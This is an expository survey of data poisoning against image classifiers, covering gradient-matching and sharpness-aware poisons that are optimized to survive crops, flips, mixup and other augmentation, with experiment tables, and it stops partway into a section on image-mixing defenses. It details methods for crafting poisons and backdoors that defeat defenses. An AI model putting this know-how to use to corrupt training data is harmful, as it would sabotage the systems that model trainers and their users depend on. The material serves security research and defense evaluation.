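# Data poisons built to survive data augmentation

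## How augmentation disrupts a poison and how a poisoner can plan for it

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the examples a machine learning model learns from. In image classification, the alteration is often a faint pattern of noise that a person would not notice. Training these models routinely includes data augmentation, which randomly changes each image every time it is used, for example by shifting it a few pixels, mirroring it or blending it with another picture. Engineers adopted augmentation because it makes models more accurate on new images. It also tends to disrupt poisons, because a pattern computed for one exact arrangement of pixels reaches the model in a different arrangement.

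Augmentation can disrupt a poison as a side effect. This makes it an attractive defense, because most people who train image models already use it and it often doesn't reduce accuracy. But the usual augmentation recipes are public, so a poisoner who expects crops and flips can compute a pattern that still works after them. The defense has no proof behind it, so the remaining protection has to be measured experimentally.

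### The poisoner, the trainer and three goals

The poisoner alters the training images, and the trainer chooses the augmentation and trains a model on them. Poisoners include attackers and people who add noise to their own photographs so that nobody else can train a useful model on them. Papers about the second group often call the trainer "the attacker" because the trainer breaks the owner's protection.

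NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts data poisoning by the poisoner's goal. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misclassify any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Availability poisoning degrades the model's performance on all inputs.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the targeted goal with a security system that classifies luggage. The poisoner controls a small part of the training set and wants the system to pass one particular bag. The poisoned images look ordinary to a human checker and have correct labels, which makes this a clean-label poison. The trained system scores normally on its validation images and fails only on that bag. In the paper's threat model, the poisoner usually alters less than 1% of the training images and may change each pixel value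 only up to a fixed limit, for instance 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The poisoner knows the architecture of the trainer's network but not its starting weights, the order of the images or the random draws of the augmentation.

A backdoor requires more of the poisoner, who must alter training images and then place the trigger on an image at test time, but the poisoner does not have to choose the victim image in advance. The simplest version pastes a small patch onto some training images and relabels them. Clean-label versions do not change the labels and typically need more poisoned images.

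Image owners pursue the third goal, making data useless for training. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, study owners who add noise within a bound such as 8/255 before they publish their pictures. The owners succeed when a model trained on those pictures has low accuracy on clean test images. For the other two goals, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials or test images on which the model gives the answer the poisoner chose.

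### A problem with another problem inside it

In all three cases the poisoner controls the data and cares about the model, and the trainer's own optimization stands between the two. Suppose the training set holds $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the poisoner adds a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to some of them. The trainer fits the weights $\theta$ of a network $F$ by making a loss $\mathcal{L}$ small. For a targeted attack that should give one image $x^*$ the wrong label $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$, the poisoner faces

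$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^*, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big)$$

$$\text{where} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(t(x_i + \Delta_i), \theta),\, y_i\big).$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the perturbations that respect the bound and change only the images the poisoner controls. The first line is the poisoner's problem and the second is the trainer's. Augmentation is represented by $t$, a random transformation drawn from the trainer's recipe $T$. Geiping and colleagues write the same two levels without $t$. An owner who wants to make data useless would change the first line to aim for a high loss on clean test images. In a plain backdoor, the poisoner picks $\Delta$ by a rule such as "paste this patch" instead of optimizing it.

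To solve the problem exactly, the poisoner has to know how the finished weights would respond to a change in one pixel of one training image. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, early attacks on classical models such as support vector machines tackled the two-level problem directly, but they required an exact solution of the inner level. No such solution is available for deep networks. They are trained through a long run of small gradient steps, and the poisoner would have to differentiate through all of them. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the full length at roughly 100,000 steps in its setting. Even with enough computing power, the poisoner would be differentiating the wrong run, because the trainer starts from different random weights and goes through the images in a different order.

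So the poisoner approximates, using a surrogate model that stands in for the network the trainer has not built yet. Huang and colleagues let a surrogate take only two training steps on the poisoned data, measured the loss on the target image, and adjusted the poison to lower it. Poisons made with a single surrogate overfitted to that network's weights at one stage of training and failed to steer newly initialized networks. The team therefore averaged over 24 surrogates at staggered stages of training and restarted each from new random weights when its schedule ran out. Geiping and colleagues later replaced these simulated training steps with gradient matching, which alters the poisoned images until training on them pushes the weights in the direction the poisoner wants. This method can work with one pretrained surrogate.

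### What the augmentations do to an image

A poison can overfit to the position of its pixels much as it overfits to a surrogate's weights. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) describes the standard augmentation recipe for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs that many of these experiments use. The program pads each 32 × 32 image with four pixels of zeros on every side, cuts a random 32 × 32 window out of the result (the crop), and mirrors the window left to right half of the time (the flip). The window has 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions, so with the flip each image has 162 versions, only one of which is the image as the poisoner saved it. In a training run of 200 passes through the data, the model trains on that version about once.

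Stronger augmentations remove or mix content. Cutout, which DeVries and Taylor introduced, sets the pixels in a randomly placed square to zero and keeps the label. For CIFAR-10 they chose a square 16 pixels wide, which may extend past the edge of the image.

In mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced in *mixup* (2017), the model trains on a weighted average of two images and of their labels:

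$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha).$$

The setting $\alpha$ greatly affects how well a defense works. At $\alpha = 1$, which Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, every value of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best for them. At those settings, most draws of $\lambda$ fall near 0 or 1, so most images are barely mixed.

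CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, write it with a mask $M$ that is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B.$$

The rectangle takes up a share $1-\lambda$ of the image, so the labels mix in proportion to area.

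MaxUp is a rule for choosing among augmented copies, and it works with any of the operations above. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, make $m$ random copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$ of each image and train only on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{i \le m} \mathcal{L}(x'_i, \theta)\Big].$$

Ordinary augmentation minimizes the average loss over an image's augmented copies, not the maximum. For copies made with small Gaussian noise, Gong and colleagues prove that taking the maximum adds a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. This penalty favors models whose loss changes little when pixels change a little. The first-order term that produces it cancels in the average.

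### Why the poison weakens

Augmentations change the perturbation $\delta$ in a poisoned image $x + \delta$ in different ways. A crop or flip keeps most of $\delta$ at full strength but moves its values to different pixels, where they may push the model the other way. Mixup shrinks $\delta$ to $\lambda\delta$ and adds a second image and part of its label. Cutout and CutMix remove part of $\delta$ and leave the rest at full strength.

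Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) apply similar reasoning to patch backdoors in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. CutMix can cut the patch apart, but a blended image still shows the whole patch, only fainter, so the model can still associate it with the poisoner's class.

They also explain the effect through the model's decision boundary. A targeted attack, on their account, succeeds by bending that boundary around a single image, which creates a small pocket of wrong answers among right ones. Mixup trains the model to behave roughly linearly between examples, and that tends to remove small pockets. This is harder for a poisoner to plan around than damage to the pixel pattern. A poisoner can try to adjust the pattern to compensate for damage, but a model that resists forming pockets would resist any poison that depends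 on one.

Augmentation's effect on poisons varies more than the theory suggests. Huang and colleagues made their poisons with augmentation switched off. They altered 1% of the training set to make networks classify ten different birds as dogs, then trained 30 networks per bird under each of several training settings. Random crops and flips lowered the success rate somewhat, but not substantially, which surprised them. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so a shifted pattern may still produce similar responses, and averaging over 24 surrogates may have favored less brittle patterns. In contrast, the first version of Fu and colleagues' noise, designed to withstand adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss), stopped protecting images once the trainer used standard augmentation. A recent review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status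 of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), describes augmentation's effect on poisons as unpredictable. Finding out whether a given augmentation stops a given poison therefore requires testing them together.

### Optimizing for the average transformation

The main tool for planning ahead comes from a neighboring problem. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters at test time to fool a finished model. Early adversarial images often stopped working when a camera saw them from a new angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the change of angle inside the optimization. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for an altered image $x'$ that the classifier assigns to a chosen class $y$ on average over random transformations:

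$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon.$$

Here $d$ measures how different the altered and original images look after the transformation. The program can't compute the average exactly, so at each step it samples transformations, differentiates through them to estimate the gradient, and follows that estimate. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures this way and tested each under 1,000 new combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a plastic turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

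Suppose a poisoner can change each of four pixels by +1 or −1, and the effect of a change $d$ is $g \cdot d$, with $g = (3, 1, -2, 1)$. If the poisoner copies the signs of $g$, then $d = (1, 1, -1, 1)$ and the effect is 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7. If augmentation then moves every pixel one place to the right, with the last pixel wrapping around to the front, the pattern becomes $(1, 1, 1, -1)$ and the effect falls to 3 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 1.

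A poisoner who expects the shift half of the time calculates the average contribution of each pixel's change. The first pixel's change is multiplied by a weight of 3 without the shift and 1 with it, for an average of 2. The averages for the remaining pixels are −0.5, −0.5 and 2. Taking the signs of these four averages gives the changes $(1, -1, -1, 1)$.

| Pattern | Unshifted | Shifted | Average |
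|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, 1), from $g$ alone | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1), from the average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The poisoner gives up two points on the unaugmented image and gets a pattern that works equally well in both positions.

As transformations become more varied, the best pattern within a given bound becomes weaker. If all four cyclic shifts are equally likely, every pixel's average weight is 0.75, and the best pattern is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which scores 3 under every shift. Raising the score back to 7 would take changes of about 2.3 per pixel, which exceed the bound. Athalye and colleagues saw the same relation in real images, where a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

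In this small example, planning can correct for a shift in the pattern's position but cannot restore strength that the augmentation removes. If mixup halves the pattern, the score of the obvious choice falls from 7 to 3.5, and no other choice of signs does better. The obvious choice is also the best on average against cutout, if cutout is equally likely to cover any pixel. This is only a rough guide to why mixing might be harder to plan for than shifting, because real networks are not linear and mixing the labels also changes the training.

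Carrying EOT over to poisoning takes one more assumption. An adversarial example faces a model that already exists. A poison faces one that the trainer has yet to train, partly on the poison itself. Fu and colleagues adopted the technique on the argument that the two kinds of noise are similar enough for it to help. Without the terms they add for adversarial training, their objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i + \delta_i)), y_i\big),$$

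where $f_\theta$ is the surrogate, $\ell$ its loss and $\rho$ the perturbation bound. This is error-minimizing noise, which keeps the training loss so low that the model has little left to learn from the picture, with the difference that the loss must now stay low across transformed versions of the image.

### Two degrees of adaptation

Papers use "adaptive" for poisoners who plan for augmentation to quite different degrees. Some only train the surrogate with the augmentation that the trainer will use, then compute the poison on that surrogate. Borgnia and colleagues test their defenses against this kind of attack, with a clean model as the surrogate. Others also pass the poison itself through the augmentation while optimizing it. At every optimization step, Geiping and colleagues draw a random translation, crop and possibly a flip for each poisoned image, and differentiate through the operation.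 Fu and colleagues combine the two approaches, averaging the noise's gradient over several sampled transformations and then updating the surrogate on transformed images.

In the four-pixel example, retraining the surrogate changes $g$, while optimizing through the augmentation changes how the poisoner picks $d$ for a given $g$. If training with shifts made the surrogate completely insensitive to position, all entries of $g$ would be equal, and both methods would give $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. Otherwise, a poisoner who only retrains the surrogate is still fitting the pattern to the unshifted image. The success rate measured for such a poisoner is therefore a lower bound on what better planning could achieve.

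Optimizing through an augmentation requires gradients. These are easy to compute for the image operations defined above, because each is linear in the poisoned image's pixel values once the random draws are fixed. Geiping and colleagues resample their cropped images with bilinear interpolation to obtain these gradients. Operations that round pixel values, such as JPEG compression or a reduction in bit depth, have no useful gradient, so the poisoner has to estimate one. Random draws are another obstacle. Borgnia and colleagues point out that a poisoner who knows the trainer will use CutMix still cannot know where the cut will fall.

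The poisoner must also guess which augmentations the trainer will use. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) note in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* that an earlier countermeasure to unlearnable images relied on just three operations (grayscale, JPEG compression and reduced bit depth), which made it easy for image owners to prepare for. Their own method lets the trainer search among as many as 18 operations. The owner cannot respond because, as Fu and colleagues observe, nobody can change the noise on images that are already public. In a targeted attack, too, the trainer acts after the poison is in place. But a trainer who suspects nothing has no reason to depart from the standard augmentations, which are the ones the poisoner is most likely to have planned for.

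## Gradient matching with crops and flips built in

Geiping and colleagues made gradient-matching poisons with and without random crops and flips in the optimization, then trained new models on them. For poisons optimized without crops and flips, applying these augmentations during training cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%. Poisons optimized with crops and flips succeeded 91.25% of the time under the same augmentations.

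### Imitating a mislabeled image

To make a model classify one photograph of an otter as a Labrador retriever, an unrestricted poisoner could simply add that photograph to the training set with the label "Labrador retriever". Every training step that lowered the loss on the photograph would move the model toward the wrong answer. A clean-label poisoner cannot mislabel images, and instead alters ordinary pictures of Labradors so that training on them has a similar effect.

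Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(F(x^*, \theta), y^{\mathrm{adv}})$ be the adversarial loss, which is low when the model gives the target image $x^*$ the poisoner's label. Its gradient and the average gradient of the $P$ poisoned images are

$$g_{\mathrm{adv}} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta), \qquad g_{p} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta), y_i\big).$$

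If the trainer takes a small step of size $\alpha$ against the poison gradient, the adversarial loss becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g_p) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha \langle g_{\mathrm{adv}}, g_p \rangle.$$

The loss falls when the inner product is positive, which happens when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Ideally $g_p$ would equal $g_{\mathrm{adv}}$ at every set of weights the trainer's network passes through. But gradients change greatly in size during training, so Geiping and colleagues match only the direction, by minimizing

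$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\mathrm{adv}}, g_p \rangle}{\|g_{\mathrm{adv}}\| \, \|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The poisoner trains one surrogate on clean data, freezes its weights and adjusts only the perturbations $\Delta_i$.

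The attack's success depends heavily on its objective. On ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, comparing gradients by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity lowered the success rate from 91.25% to 61.25%. Feature collision, an older objective that makes poisoned images resemble the target in the network's last feature layer, succeeded 3.75% of the time, compared with 90% for gradient matching in the same test.

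Gradient matching also takes little computation. Each step requires a second derivative, which measures how the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the pixels, but only for the poisoned images. Geiping and colleagues put the total computation at the equivalent of about one pass through the training data, and estimate that MetaPoison, with its 24 surrogates, takes the equivalent of as many as 8,893 passes.

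### Sending the gradient back through a crop

The program starts from random noise within the perturbation bound and improves it over 250 steps. At each step it randomly transforms every poisoned image and computes $\mathcal{B}$ on the results. It then works out how each pixel of the saved image should change to lower $\mathcal{B}$, adjusts the pixels and clips the perturbation to the bound. The program runs this procedure from eight random starting points and keeps the set of perturbations with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

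A randomly placed crop generally does not line up with the original pixel grid. Bilinear resampling therefore calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of the four original pixels around it. If the sampling point lies a fraction $a$ of the way across and $b$ of the way down between them, the new pixel is

$$q = (1-a)(1-b)\,p_{00} + a(1-b)\,p_{10} + (1-a)b\,p_{01} + ab\,p_{11}.$$

The same weights carry the gradient back to the saved image. Suppose $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0$, so the new pixel is 75% of the left-hand original and 25% of the right-hand one. If raising the new pixel by one unit would raise $\mathcal{B}$ by 0.4, raising the left-hand original by one unit adds 0.3 and raising the right-hand one adds 0.1. An original pixel that feeds several new pixels receives the sum of their contributions, and a pixel outside the crop receives no gradient in that step. After a flip, each contribution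 goes back to the mirrored position.

For a drawn transformation $t$, written as a matrix $A_t$ acting on the pixel values, the calculation amounts to multiplying by the transpose:

$$\nabla_{\Delta}\, \mathcal{B} = A_t^{\top}\, \nabla_{t(x+\Delta)}\, \mathcal{B}.$$

The next step uses a new draw, so over 250 steps the program carries out a form of expectation over transformation.

### How long the alignment has to last

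The poisoner aligns the gradients at one set of weights, but the trainer's network starts from different weights and changes them thousands of times. Geiping and colleagues prove a result about when the attack would still work. Let $\theta^k$ be the trainer's weights after $k$ steps of gradient descent on the full training loss $\mathcal{L}$, with step size $\alpha_k$, and let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between the gradients of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$. If the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ changes no faster than a constant $L$ times the distance the weights move, then

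$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^{k+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^k) - \alpha_k \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}\| \|\nabla \mathcal{L}\| \cos\gamma_k + \alpha_k^2 L \|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2.$$

The second term on the right is the poisoner's gain from the alignment, and the third is the most that curvature can take back. The adversarial loss is certain to fall when

$$\alpha_k L < \cos\gamma_k \, \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^k)\|}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^k)\|}.$$

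(The paper's proposition prints the ratio of the two norms upside down, but its proof derives the form used here.) The second half of the proposition covers the whole training run and also assumes that $\cos\gamma_k$ stays above a fixed positive number from some step onward. The gradient of the adversarial loss then shrinks to zero, provided that the trainer's steps do not shrink too quickly. Ordinary training thus ends at a stationary point of the adversarial loss, even though the trainer never sees that loss. A stationary point need not have a low adversarial loss, so the proposition does not guarantee that the model misclassifies the target.

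Geiping and colleagues say their strongest assumption is that the alignment lasts. The poisoner optimizes for it at only one set of weights. The poisoner also computes $\mathcal{B}$ over only the poisoned images, while the angle in the proposition depends on the full training set, which is typically at least 99% clean. The team measured the alignment during one clean and one poisoned training run. In the clean run it became negative after an early phase, so ordinary training was pushing the model away from the poisoner's label. In the poisoned run it stayed positive on average. The assumption therefore looks reasonable for that run, but the method doesn't guarantee it for others.

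Augmentation is a further threat to the alignment, because the trainer computes gradients on cropped and flipped images.

### The augmentation experiment

The main test used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues drew ten random cases, each with a target image, a wrong label and 500 training images (1% of the training set) to alter within a bound of 16/255. For each case, they made one poisoned dataset and trained eight newly initialized networks on it for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. Runs with augmentation used the standard CIFAR-10 recipe.

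| Surrogates | Poisoner optimizes through augmentation | Trainer augments | Success rate ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 100.00% ± 0.00 |
| 1 | No | Yes | 32.50% ± 12.27 |
| 8 | No | Printed as "no", probably yes | 78.75% ± 11.77 |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 91.25% ± 6.14 |

The published table probably has a misprint in the eight-surrogate row. It marks the row as a test in which the trainer did not augment, which would mean eight surrogates did worse than one under the same conditions. Geiping and colleagues also describe the ensemble as another way to make the poison robust, and say that differentiable augmentation achieves as much without the extra computation. That comparison makes sense only if the trainer augmented in both rows.

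Every attack succeeded when neither side augmented, so the failures in the other single-surrogate rows directly measure protection. Crops and flips stopped 67.5% of the attacks that had not been optimized for them and 8.75% of those that had. The difference is much larger than the standard errors, which reflect variation among the ten cases because the eight networks in a case share a target and a poisoned dataset. The experiment shows that an eight-surrogate ensemble is unnecessary, but ten cases are too few to establish that optimizing through augmentation beats it, since the gap of 12.5 points is about as large as the uncertainty.

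In this setup, the accuracy on clean validation images was 92.2%, and in related runs poisoning changed it by only about 0.1 points.

Geiping and colleagues also applied the idea to differentially private training, a defense that randomizes the training steps instead of the images. The trainer limits the size of the gradients and adds noise to them, so that no small group of images has much influence. Reducing the attack success rate below 15% this way lowered validation accuracy by more than 20 points. The researchers then added the same kind of limits and noise to the poisoner's calculation, drawing new noise at every step, and found that even this simple change worked well against the defense.

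### ImageNet, other networks and a commercial service

Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes. Gradient matching took less than four hours of processor time and used a publicly available pretrained network as the surrogate. With 0.05% of the images altered within a bound of 8/255, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a newly trained ResNet-18. The trainer again used random crops and flips. This result is less well supported than the CIFAR-10 figures because the team trained only one network for each of its ten cases.

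The poisoner may not know which images the trainer will collect. In another ImageNet test, the team randomly discarded half of the trainer's data, including half of the poison, and the attack succeeded in all five runs. With 70% discarded, it succeeded in three of five.

An unfamiliar network is a greater obstacle. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that compares attacks on the same 100 cases. In its test of networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the poisoner alters 1% of the images within a bound of 8/255, half the bound used in the augmentation experiment. The surrogate is normally a ResNet-18, and the benchmark tests the poison on that design and two others: MobileNet-V2, a compact network, and VGG11, an older and simpler one. Four earlier attacks, including two backdoors, succeeded at most 4% of the time on any of the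 three.

| Surrogates for gradient matching | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
| Two of each network | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

Adding more copies of ResNet-18 to the surrogates did not improve the attack on VGG11, but including VGG11 itself raised the attack's success rate from 7% to 35%. As with crops and flips, the attack worked better when the poisoner prepared for the specific variation the trainer would introduce.

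The hardest test was on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on uploaded images without revealing how. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet with 0.1% of the images altered under a looser bound of 32/255. Using one target, they trained the service's model five times. The poisoner's label was among the model's five most likely answers in every run, but it was the top answer in only one. The other experiments counted only a top answer as a success.

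### Preparing for a less favorable model

Crops and flips vary the images, but the trainer's network can also differ from the surrogate in its starting weights, training schedule or architecture. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, make the poison on a surrogate that they have deliberately changed for the worse. Many different sets of weights can fit a poisoned dataset well. A poisoner would ideally find the one for which the poison works least well and optimize against that. Searching all of them is impractical, so He and colleagues search close to the surrogate's weights $\theta^*$:

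$$\min_{\Delta} \; \max_{\|v\| \le r} \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^* + v).$$

Here $v$ is a change to the weights and $r$ limits its size. The method's name comes from "sharpness", a measure of how quickly a loss rises when the weights change. A poison whose effect disappears after a small change to the weights has a sharp adversarial loss, and the method favors poisons with a flatter loss.

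To combine this with gradient matching, He and colleagues take a single step in the direction that raises the adversarial loss fastest,

$$\hat{v} = r \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^*)}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^*)\|},$$

with $r = 0.05$. They compute the adversarial gradient at $\theta^* + \hat{v}$ instead of $\theta^*$ and leave the rest of the cosine objective alone. This adds little computation.

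With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the change raised the success rate from 72.9% to 80.1% at a bound of 16/255, and from 35.4% to 48.4% at 8/255. The success rate improved most on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, rising from 62.1% to 86.8% at 8/255.

He and colleagues also varied the trainer's method and network. The sharpness-aware poison beat ordinary gradient matching by about 5 to 8 points in every test, including those with cutout and mixup, although mixup weakened both. When the trainer switched from ResNet-18 to VGG11, ordinary gradient matching fell from 73.1% to 42.9%, and the sharpness-aware version fell from 80.1% to 47.6%. The method made the poison stronger but, in this comparison, no less sensitive to a change of network. That seems reasonable, because the search covers only small changes to one network's weights, and VGG11 has different weights.

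### Objects seen from new angles

In the experiments so far, the poisoner had the exact image that the model would later misclassify, but a real object looks different whenever the camera or the light moves. Preparing for several images at once lowers the success rate for each. When Geiping and colleagues kept the poisoned images at 1% of the training set but spread them over four unrelated targets, the success rate per target fell from 90% to 36.25%.

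*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of 20 cars, each photographed about 100 times through a full rotation. When the poisoner had only one photograph of a car, ordinary gradient matching worked mainly on views from similar angles. The main experiments gave the poisoner ten photographs of a car and measured the success rate on the rest.

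Chen and colleagues argue that matching only the direction of the gradients is too weak for this task. The poisoned images carry correct labels, so the network already has a low loss on them and their gradients are small. The mislabeled target has a large gradient. A poison gradient that points the right way but is small may not outweigh the clean images. They therefore multiply the cosine objective by the squared distance between the gradients:

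$$\|g_{\mathrm{adv}} - g_p\|^2 \cdot \mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta).$$

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered by at most 16/255, this raised the success rate by an average of 19.49 percentage points across four networks. The gain was largest on a small network, from 30.38% to 76.48%, and smaller on ResNet-18, from 82.40% to 90.13%. The new objective also helped with a single fixed target. On the Schwarzschild benchmark, with one ResNet-18 surrogate, the average success rate across the three networks rose from 29.67% to 38%. Chen and colleagues also photographed five other objects, including a cup and a tripod, from different viewpoints in two settings with different backgrounds and lighting. In tests on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 54.92% of the photographs that the poisoner had not used.

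Ordinary gradient matching succeeded less often when Chen and colleagues applied crops and flips to the poisoner's photographs of the target. These changes don't show the target from new viewpoints, such as the other side of a car, and they force the poison to use some of its limited strength on variations that never occur at test time.

The same paper repeats the augmentation experiment with cars as targets and adds a combination the first experiment didn't test, in which the poisoner prepares for augmentation but the trainer uses none.

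| Poisoner prepares | Trainer augments | Direction only | Direction and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82.40% | 90.13% |
| No | Yes | 38.76% | 62.88% |
| No | No | 39.26% | 79.42% |
| Yes | No | 12.14% | 33.57% |

Building the poisons with augmentation again more than doubled the success of the direction-only attack against a trainer who augments. Against a trainer who doesn't, these poisons did worse than ones built without augmentation. The drop is much larger than simple averaging over positions would suggest. One possible reason is that the poisoner's surrogate also trains with augmentation, so it may rely on different image features from a network trained without it. The experiment changes the surrogate and the poison together, so it can't separate their effects.

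Chen and colleagues suggest that a poisoner who doesn't know whether the trainer will augment should craft the poisons without augmentation, because the attack then works moderately well either way. Based on the figures for their combined objective, crafting with augmentation has the higher expected success rate only if the trainer is more than about 63% likely to augment. For crops and flips, the likelihood is probably higher than that. A trainer could turn augmentation off to weaken poisons crafted with it, but would usually lose accuracy and be more exposed to poisons crafted without it.

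Some other operations had a much stronger effect. When the trainer compressed every training image as a JPEG, the success rate of the combined objective fell from 90.13% to 0.07%, and the model's accuracy fell from 91.99% to 83.60%. Reducing the number of brightness levels lowered the success rate to 2.48% and accuracy to 89.28%, while blurring did almost nothing. The poisoner had not optimized for any of these operations, so the JPEG result is comparable to the 32.5% in Geiping and colleagues' experiment, where the poison was also not optimized for the trainer's operations. It does not show how well compression would work against a poisoner who expected it.

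### Retests and the choice of target

Later measurements of gradient matching differ widely, even for the same dataset, network and share of poisoned images. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned.

| Test | Bound 8/255 | Bound 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 45% | 91.25% |
| He and colleagues | 35.4% | 72.9% |
| Han and colleagues | 75% | 95% |

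He and colleagues attribute their lower figures to longer training. They trained for 160 epochs instead of 40 and found that the poison's success declined slightly as training went on. But longer training cannot be the whole explanation, because Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained for 200 epochs and measured the highest rates of the three, though with only 20 trials per bound. At the low end, the attack succeeded in 35% of 100 tests in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025).

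Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of target images. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 CIFAR-10 test images of airplanes with each of the nine wrong labels, training eight networks for every combination. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were near the average. About 59% succeeded on all eight networks, and about 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. An experiment with ten random targets, like the original augmentation test, could easily draw a set that is unusually vulnerable or resistant.

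Xu and colleagues found that they could often predict how hard a test image would be to attack without running the attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often the networks labeled each test image correctly during training. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 most consistently recognized images and 93.83% of the time on the 50 least consistently recognized. Some of this gap probably has nothing to do with poison, since across all ten classes a clean network already gave the poisoner's label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label.

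They recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets. That is a demanding test of an attack, but a defense such as augmentation should be tested on the easiest targets. A poisoner who can choose among several targets will pick an easy one, so an average over random images can overstate the protection that crops and flips provide.

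## Image mixing tested against a poisoner who expects it

Augmentations that blend or cover images might be harder for a poisoner to plan for than crops and flips, because they weaken a poison instead of only moving it. Borgnia and colleagues tested five of them against gradient matching, first with a poisoner who ignored the augmentation and then with one who knew about it. Knowing about it helped the poisoner in four of the five cases. Only MaxUp combined with cutout kept most of its protective effect.

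### Five augmentations and two poisoners

The trainer used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the poisoner altered 1% of the images within a bound of 16/255. Each reported rate is an average over 20 trials, each with a random target image, a random wrong label and a new network trained from scratch. The trainer used crops and flips for every network, including the undefended ones. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against the undefended networks, close to Geiping and colleagues' result for poisons optimized through crops and flips.

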